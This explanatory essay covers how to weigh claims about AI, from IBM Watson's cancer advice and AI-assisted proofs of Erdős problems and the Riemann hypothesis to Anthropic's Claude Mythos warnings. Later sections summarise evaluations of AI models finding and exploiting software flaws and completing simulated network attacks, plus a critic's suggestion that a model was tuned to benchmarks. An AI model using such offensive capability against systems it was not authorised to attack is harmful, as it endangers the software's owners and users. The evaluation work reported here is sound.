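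Watson probably helped most where there were no specialists. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time, and general doctors there could give patients advice close to a New York specialist's. But these doctors were also the least able to notice Watson's mistakes. In an American study of 88 breast cancer patients, doctors new to the disease agreed with Watson 63% of the time without its help and 88% with it, while breast cancer specialists did not change their answers.

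Some of Watson's mistakes could have been serious. Internal IBM slides from 2017 described it recommending a drug for a 65-year-old man with severe bleeding, even though the drug carries a warning against giving it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe advice came from tests of the system and did not concern real patients (Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018). No patients were harmed, according to Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (2018). IBM said it had improved the software and that Watson's cancer products had supported the care of more than 84,000 people.

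The known harm was mostly financial. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson's cancer advice, so a hospital treating 1,000 patients a year could spend up to $1 million on advice its specialists already knew. By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and customers had dropped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M.

### Questions for a seller

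Buyers could have discovered most of these problems by asking five questions. The last column applies the questions to a program that a shop owner is considering for her accounts.

| Question | Where it would have helped | What the shop owner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company measure? | Watson | Does "closed without error" mean that an accountant checked the result? |
| On whose data? | Watson, Delphia | Can I try it on my own suppliers' handwritten invoices? |
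| Compared with what? | DoNotPay | How many mistakes does a human bookkeeper make on the same invoices? |
| How often did it fail, and how badly? | Watson, Nate | Can I see every mistake from last month, including the most expensive one? |
| How much of the work did people do? | Nate | Who corrects the program's work, and will they see my records? |

The last question is worth asking even of honest companies. Many have people check what their AI produces, and a customer may prefer that. But a service that depends on human work may become more expensive or slower as it grows. The customer should also know that strangers are reading her invoices.

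Nate's investors allegedly received false answers, so a buyer should rely on a test she controls when possible. Advisory Board, which advises hospitals, told them to make sellers prove that a system works on the hospital's own data, in realistic conditions, before the hospital commits to it. An honest seller may still refuse because such a trial is expensive or raises privacy problems. Suppose 30% of sellers with a working program would refuse, as would 90% of those without one. A refusal would then lower the shop owner's belief that the program works from 20% to about 8%. That is a good reason to look elsewhere, but it doesn't prove fraud.

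### Why exposed claims are a biased sample

Someone had already found a problem with the claim in all these cases. The SEC sues companies over AI claims it considers false, so a list of such lawsuits would contain only alleged falsehoods even if nearly every AI company were honest.

The number of cases is also a poor measure of how often companies make false claims. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, fewer than the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The fall could reflect officials' priorities as easily as companies' behaviour. Some false claims never reach a regulator because experts expose them first, as mathematicians did in 2025 when an OpenAI executive wrongly said that GPT-5 had solved several of Paul Erdős's open problems.

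A case against a company is also poor evidence about what AI will be able to do later. If the prosecutors are right, anyone who doubted in 2021 that Nate's AI could shop unaided was correct. But anyone who concluded from Nate that no AI could order groceries on a website would have been wrong within four years. By the time prosecutors charged Saniger, OpenAI had released Operator, an AI agent that could do this, although it handed control back to the user to enter payment details.

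Whether doubting every AI product helps buyers depends on how many of the products work. These ten cases don't show that, because regulators could bring the same ten whether most products work or most fail. Suppose a shop owner could buy 100 AI products, and that each one that works would save her $2,000 while each one that doesn't would cost her $3,000. If only 20 work, refusing them all avoids $240,000 in losses but gives up $40,000 in savings. If 80 work, refusing them all avoids $60,000 in losses but gives up $160,000 in savings.

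## When doubt leads people to dismiss real advances

Mathematics provides the clearest record of people doubting true claims about AI. Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI companies made one notorious false claim about mathematics and several true ones, and mathematicians could check them.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website that labels the problems "open" or "solved". The Decoder explained that "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

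In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

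Some commentators took the mistake as a sign of what AI could do. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", and that GPT-5 had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. But Weil had presented them as new, not GPT-5. GPT-5's literature search was useful, since it found solutions that even the keeper of the list had missed. The episode was good evidence that OpenAI's executives did not check their claims carefully, but it gave little indication of what the next model could do.

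Two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that they had used AI to solve Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Anyone who had concluded from the two false claims that AI could not solve an open Erdős problem was proved wrong within ten days of the second.

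Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) also reports how often AI failed. In January a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 problems marked "open", solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team's system solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each.

### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

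On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a much more important result. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points, among a given number on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed the answer Erdős conjectured in 1946, but an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Weil had made his false claim only seven months earlier, but it doesn't seem to have affected their judgement,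 because they could read the proof.

In August OpenAI announced ten more results, including one on a problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Yuen's response, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), begins with "Wow" and describes "a complicated mix of feelings". In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

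On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers, including its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that reactions ranged "from excitement to frustration". They themselves thought AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems. Much of the frustration was about the writing. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who said that even experts found most of the papers hard to read, and that someone had got a clearer version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude.

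On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average spacing. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code and a short note, but not the written versions, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

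The announcement that the Anthropic mathematician Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis came at a suspicious time. The company's shares had started trading the day before, and some people questioned both the proof and the motive, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Alpöge admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive. The mathematician Kit Yates gave his first post, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), the subtitle "Huge news, if true".

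### Why a proof in Lean doesn't depend on trusting the company

Alpöge wrote his code in Lean, a free, open-source language for mathematical proofs. Proofs in ordinary papers skip steps that an expert can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. As with checking a completed sudoku, the result doesn't depend on who filled in the steps.

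Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most research. In Hales's own field, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" can still mislead people. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about such a claim. The volunteers and researchers who maintain the Lean language and its main library, Mathlib, used these questions to check Alpöge's code.

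The first is whether the code states the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard shows a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, he found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code next to a paper might easily have assumed it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, the library already contained a statement that experts had examined.

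Buzzard's second question is whether the code runs. When Anthropic asked him to look at its Fermat code, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people ran the Riemann code, and all got the same file of raw proof steps.

The code must also prove the intended theorem. The communities put the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that the statement matched what Alpöge's code proved.

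Finally, the kernel could contain a bug that lets a false proof through, as Lean's once did. The communities therefore ran the raw proof through several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages. Claude wrote one of them, according to 虎嗅网, so a sceptic might want to ignore its result, but the official kernel and the other checkers also accepted the proof.

On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Bayes' rule shows why a sceptic should have changed her mind so quickly. Suppose she thought there was a 1% chance that Anthropic had a correct proof. An announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise that only to 1.5%. If a correct proof was sure to pass all the checks and a false one had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing,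 the checks would then raise it to more than 99%, so her low opinion of the company would hardly affect the result.

The Proofs and Prompts post *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, makes a subtler objection. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof. He is right that nearly everyone who accepts the Riemann proof relies on somebody else, but they rely on dozens of people who don't sell Claude, any of whom could have become famous by finding a mistake.

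Most opposition to the proof concerned matters other than its correctness. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a few hours before the communities announced their result. It said that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty", that nobody understood it, and that AI companies use such milestones as publicity and need democratic oversight. Only the first point is a reason to doubt the proof, and it is weak because nobody can be fully certain of a long human proof either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a human's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

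Critics are right that nobody understands the proof, and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expects that understanding it will take a long time. But mathematicians accepted the result before they understood the proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran the code himself, called the result "a human triumph", according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). By 27 November Yates had dropped his earlier qualifier, "if true". He wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) that AI had overtaken people in what may be the hardest kind of thinking they do.

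Lean can't show who had the ideas. Alpöge says that he chose the direction and that Claude found the crucial chain of steps, after months of work together. Outsiders have to take his and Anthropic's word for how they divided the work. But it is hard to doubt that Claude did a great deal of it. No human had a proof to give it, and, as Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

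### How forecasters did

A proof checker can't verify most claims about AI's future, so people have to estimate how likely those claims are. Some forecasters have recorded their predictions, which others can score.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists had given it 8.6%.

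Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck than a single outcome with a 2.3% chance, although the errors are not fully independent, because a model that improves at one test usually improves at others.

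These people overestimated at least one heavily promoted technology. They thought machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. A general dislike of hype therefore doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

A survey of 277 experts in August and September 2025 gives better evidence about reasons. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one and might do so within a year and a half. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's report on the survey, found that experts who gave high probabilities often cited this remark, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed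 company statements.

This is the closest thing to a documented case of people being misled because they discounted a claim based on its source. Press reports later said that Hassabis had been talking about Navier-Stokes, which OpenAI solved 20 months after he spoke. He was wrong about which company would do it, but his date was off by only about two months. One of the doubters instead relied on the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had no AI to sell but was badly wrong in saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

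Memories of hype were only one possible reason for the low forecasts. Doubters also pointed out that mathematicians had solved just one of the seven problems since 2000, and thought the rest needed ideas that language models could not produce. The survey doesn't show how much each reason affected the forecasts.

The wording of the question also lowered the forecasts, because it counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped run the survey, therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. The experts' 10% forecast will almost certainly prove too high under the strict wording, although AI has already done the mathematics. For 2030, Mayland gave 40%, twice the typical forecast, and his biggest consideration was how seriously to take Hassabis, as he says in the Forecasting Research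 Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

People who expect fast progress make mistakes too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
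| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Very hard mathematics questions (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Hacking-contest tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |

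Even the enthusiasts who made forecasts in AI Digest's survey underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they don't represent forecasters in general, and the results cover only one year.

Most forecasts that predicted progress much too soon have come from people with something to sell, such as the carmakers who promised robotaxis by 2020 or 2021. Keeping those promises required companies to build vehicles, satisfy regulators and keep passengers safe, whereas progress on a benchmark requires only a higher score. A reader who adds a few years to every AI forecast because of robotaxis may therefore be right about products but wrong about test results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that company leaders have also predicted AI that matches or surpasses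 people by dates between 2026 and 2029. Most of those dates have yet to pass.

### The AI effect

People can also accept that a machine has done something but decide that it no longer matters. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

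Chess is the standard example. For decades people treated it as a test of deep thought, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many said the computer had merely searched through millions of positions a second.

Sceptics had a point, because a task can turn out to have been a poor test of intelligence. Deep Blue won chess games by search, but it couldn't hold a conversation or recognise a pawn in a photograph. People had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, since chess is hard for people, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Mayland warns forecasters against the related mistake of judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. Complex calculation may be easy for machines while picking up a cup is difficult, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

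The same objection applied to the early Erdős results. Most of Erdős's problems come from areas of mathematics that suit language models, and they vary enormously in difficulty. Someone who tries a system on hundreds of them and reports only the successes will make it look better at mathematics in general than it is.

A critic who calls a test poor can show good faith by naming a better one before a machine passes it. One mathematician in the 2025 survey did this, writing that Olympiad problems take gifted pupils an afternoon and need only known techniques, while a Millennium Prize problem can take a whole career. AI met that standard in 2026. The critic could still ask how much Alpöge helped, which is a fair question about one proof, but can't fairly go back to saying that the problems were too easy.

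In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky argues that the proof is hard to explain away because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that just a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

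Yudkowsky also expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. The proof doesn't establish this prediction. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can easily check every step, so a system can try again until it succeeds. No such checker exists for reading a smudged invoice, so a shop owner who is considering an AI bookkeeper has learned from the Riemann proof that language models can reason, but very little about whether this program can read her suppliers' handwriting.

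### Believing a claim and acting on it

People can act on a claim without first deciding whether it is true, by weighing how likely it is and how much harm would come from wrongly believing or wrongly dismissing it. The same person can therefore reasonably prepare for a claim about an AI product to be true and still refuse to spend money on the product.

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper hears about the program that closes accounts without supervision. She gives it a 27% chance of working, as the shop owner did after hearing from a company that exaggerates. She has two decisions to make.

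For $1,000 she could take a course in tax advice. If the program works, she will lose $20,000 worth of clients unless she has taken the course. The course is therefore worth taking if the chance that the program works is above 5%, because 5% of $20,000 is $1,000.

She could also buy the program for her own business. If it works, she gains $1,000, and if it doesn't, she loses $3,000 in fees and time spent correcting mistakes. If p is the probability that it works, buying is worthwhile when p × 1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 3,000, which is true when p is above 75%.

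| Her belief that the program works | Average result of taking the course | Average result of buying the program |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Loses $400 | Loses $2,880 |
| 27% | Gains $4,400 | Loses $1,920 |
| 80% | Gains $15,000 | Gains $200 |

At 27% she should take the course and refuse the program. If a pollster asked whether she believed the company, she would say no, but she would be better prepared than someone who said yes and did nothing. Gary Marcus uses the same reasoning to argue for preparing even at 5%.

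Small differences between low probabilities can therefore matter a great deal. A superforecaster who put the chance of the Olympiad gold medal at 2.3% and a specialist who put it at 8.6% would both have told a friend that it probably wouldn't happen. But only the specialist would have taken a precaution that cost one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent. Neither would have come close to buying a product that depended on the medal being won.

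Because precautions can be worth taking even when the chance of harm is low, people who sell them have a reason to exaggerate the danger. People also suspect AI companies of doing this when they warn about their own models, such as Claude Mythos. If the college that runs the tax course told the bookkeeper she stood to lose $200,000, the course would seem worth taking at any chance above 0.5%. If she really stood to lose only $2,000, the threshold would be 50%, and at 27% she should not take the course. She should therefore ask how the college arrived at its figure, just as she would ask the program's maker how it measured accuracy.

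## Two warnings compared: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 in case people misused it, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both decisions caused alarm. GPT-2 did no obvious harm once OpenAI released it, so many people remember OpenAI's warning as a false alarm. Critics of Anthropic cited it as a reason to doubt the new warning.

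### OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could write coherently for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and fake posts, so it published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model.

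The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes OpenAI as calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain those words. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also thought other researchers could build their own copies.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) described the first day's reactions to GPT-2. Journalists were amazed and worried, while academics who worked on language were mostly negative, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The online magazine The Gradient published an appeal to OpenAI to release the model and a defence of its decision not to.

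GPT-2's writing impressed even people who knew the field. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled that in late 2016 he had searched his own model's output for a single plausible sentence. He was shocked to read a whole story by GPT-2 about unicorns that spoke English.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that these stages gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each version. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

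Huyen was right about copying. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of people in one group thought articles by GPT-2 were credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

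When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not know about every threat. OpenAI can't take much credit for preventing harm, since several other groups already had similar models. But its warning was more early than false. OpenAI had not said that harm was certain or given a date. It had described GPT-2's abilities accurately, and people have since used stronger language models for all the purposes it listed.

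### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding software flaws unknown to the software's makers and at exploiting flaws, for example to crash a program or take control of a computer. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

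Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic predicted that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences could be severe. It said it eventually wanted to make models of this class widely available, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output.

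OpenAI's evidence in 2019 was a set of test scores and hand-picked writing samples. Anthropic described specific flaws that programmers had since fixed, so outsiders could check them. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, it published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing one letter of the document produces a different code. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can compute its hash, compare it with the one already published, and confirm that the company had written the description by April.

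In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin took the hashes as a sign of Anthropic's confidence, because the company would lose credibility if it couldn't produce the flaws. But a hash can't show how serious a flaw is, or whether an older model could also have found it.

In its progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious, so the model had overrated more than a third. If the unchecked flaws were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

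### What the critics said

Three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. In June 2026, Marcus argued in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that they had been using the same "scare, hype, release" tactic for seven years. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning and that the company started selling a Mythos model only two months later.

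Simon Willison thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified, but he agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", The Decoder reported. Still, we can't infer the motive from the order of events, because a company that sincerely wanted time to repair software and build safeguards would also have issued a warning, attracted attention and then released the model. Marcus's charge would be stronger if Anthropic had said in April that it would never release such a model, but it had said the opposite.

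Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, pointed out in April that language models had been able to find and exploit software flaws for some time. His argument, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, didn't depend on anyone's motives. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws researchers gave it. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown ones. On CyberGym, a benchmark that uses known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called this "solid incremental progress".

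He was right that the ability was not new, and many people who had read alarming newspaper columns didn't know that. His benchmark comparison is less convincing. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), about 5% of CyberGym's tasks are too vague to solve reliably, so the highest realistic score is about 95%. Opus 4.6 scored roughly 28 points below that, and Mythos Preview closed 16.5 points of the gap.

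Newport also cited a test by the security company AISLE, in which small, free models recognised a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, which made the task much easier than searching a whole codebase for the flaw. One of Newport's readers pointed this out in a comment, and added that another result Newport had cited, from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, was the same AISLE test. If so, Newport had counted one piece of evidence twice.

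Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until outsiders have verified them. That is a reasonable way to treat an announcement by itself, but it doesn't justify believing the opposite, and Newport went on to suggest that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was able to check that suggestion on its own tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

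They also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which they estimated would take a human specialist 20 hours. It was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI called the model "a step up" but noted the limits of the test. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result showed that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly defended network once it had access, but not that it could defeat a good security team.

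Some commentators had made much stronger claims. In April Wiblin described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line and said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, but he still thought those abilities called for a major response.

### Epoch AI's review

In June Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview's score in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in the meantime, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

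A sceptic could fairly object that the seven-month figure depends partly on tests Anthropic created or supported. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and, as it acknowledged in its May report, supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth belongs to AISI. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the scores wrong, but it would be useful to know how far ahead the model would be without the tests Anthropic backed.

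Epoch AI could not measure progress at finding flaws in the same way, because no public benchmark was hard enough to separate the best models. Instead, it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, companies had started spending much more on searching for flaws, partly because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of model use.

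Suppose a bank spends $10,000 a month on AI searches and finds 20 flaws. If free credits let it do $30,000 worth of searching, it might find nearly 60 with the old model. So if it used the credits on a new model and found nearly 60, the higher count would be no evidence that the new model was better at finding flaws.

Reports from users were mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Opus 4.6. It judged the model as good as elite human researchers. But in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. The developers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

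The security firm XBOW came closest to comparing models on the same budget. It found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's report *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But Mythos Preview was expensive, and giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money.

Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These advantages could save a lot of work. An experienced researcher quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said AI had already been finding more flaws than people could handle, and the hard part was checking and fixing them. By 22 May, programmers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had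 reported in open-source software.

### Why some sceptics saw no lead over GPT-5.5

In May many sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and that its release had caused no disaster. They had reasonable grounds for thinking the two models were equal.

Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. On AISI's simulated network attack, that early version and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

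With only ten attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the gap between 6 and 3 is weak evidence by itself.

Many of the tests were also too easy to show which model was better. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. The gap between the models became clear only when researchers published harder benchmarks.

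The sceptics had therefore read the available scores correctly, but many of those scores did not describe the model Anthropic had warned about. Even a tie would not have proved that Anthropic was exaggerating because, as Wiblin pointed out, it could have meant that two companies had built dangerous models. He also thought the absence of a disaster was weak evidence of exaggeration, because safeguards might be working, criminals might be slow to change their habits, and victims might not yet have noticed.

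### From the June release to the November attacks

On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was giving about 150 more organisations access. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

Anthropic's public model had safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks and sent those requests to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. It tried to keep the public from using the abilities it feared, whereas OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full.

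The timing is harder to explain. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this, and eighteen days later it released one. Its engineers may already have been close to finishing the safeguards on 22 May, but the company had an obvious commercial reason to decide that they were ready.

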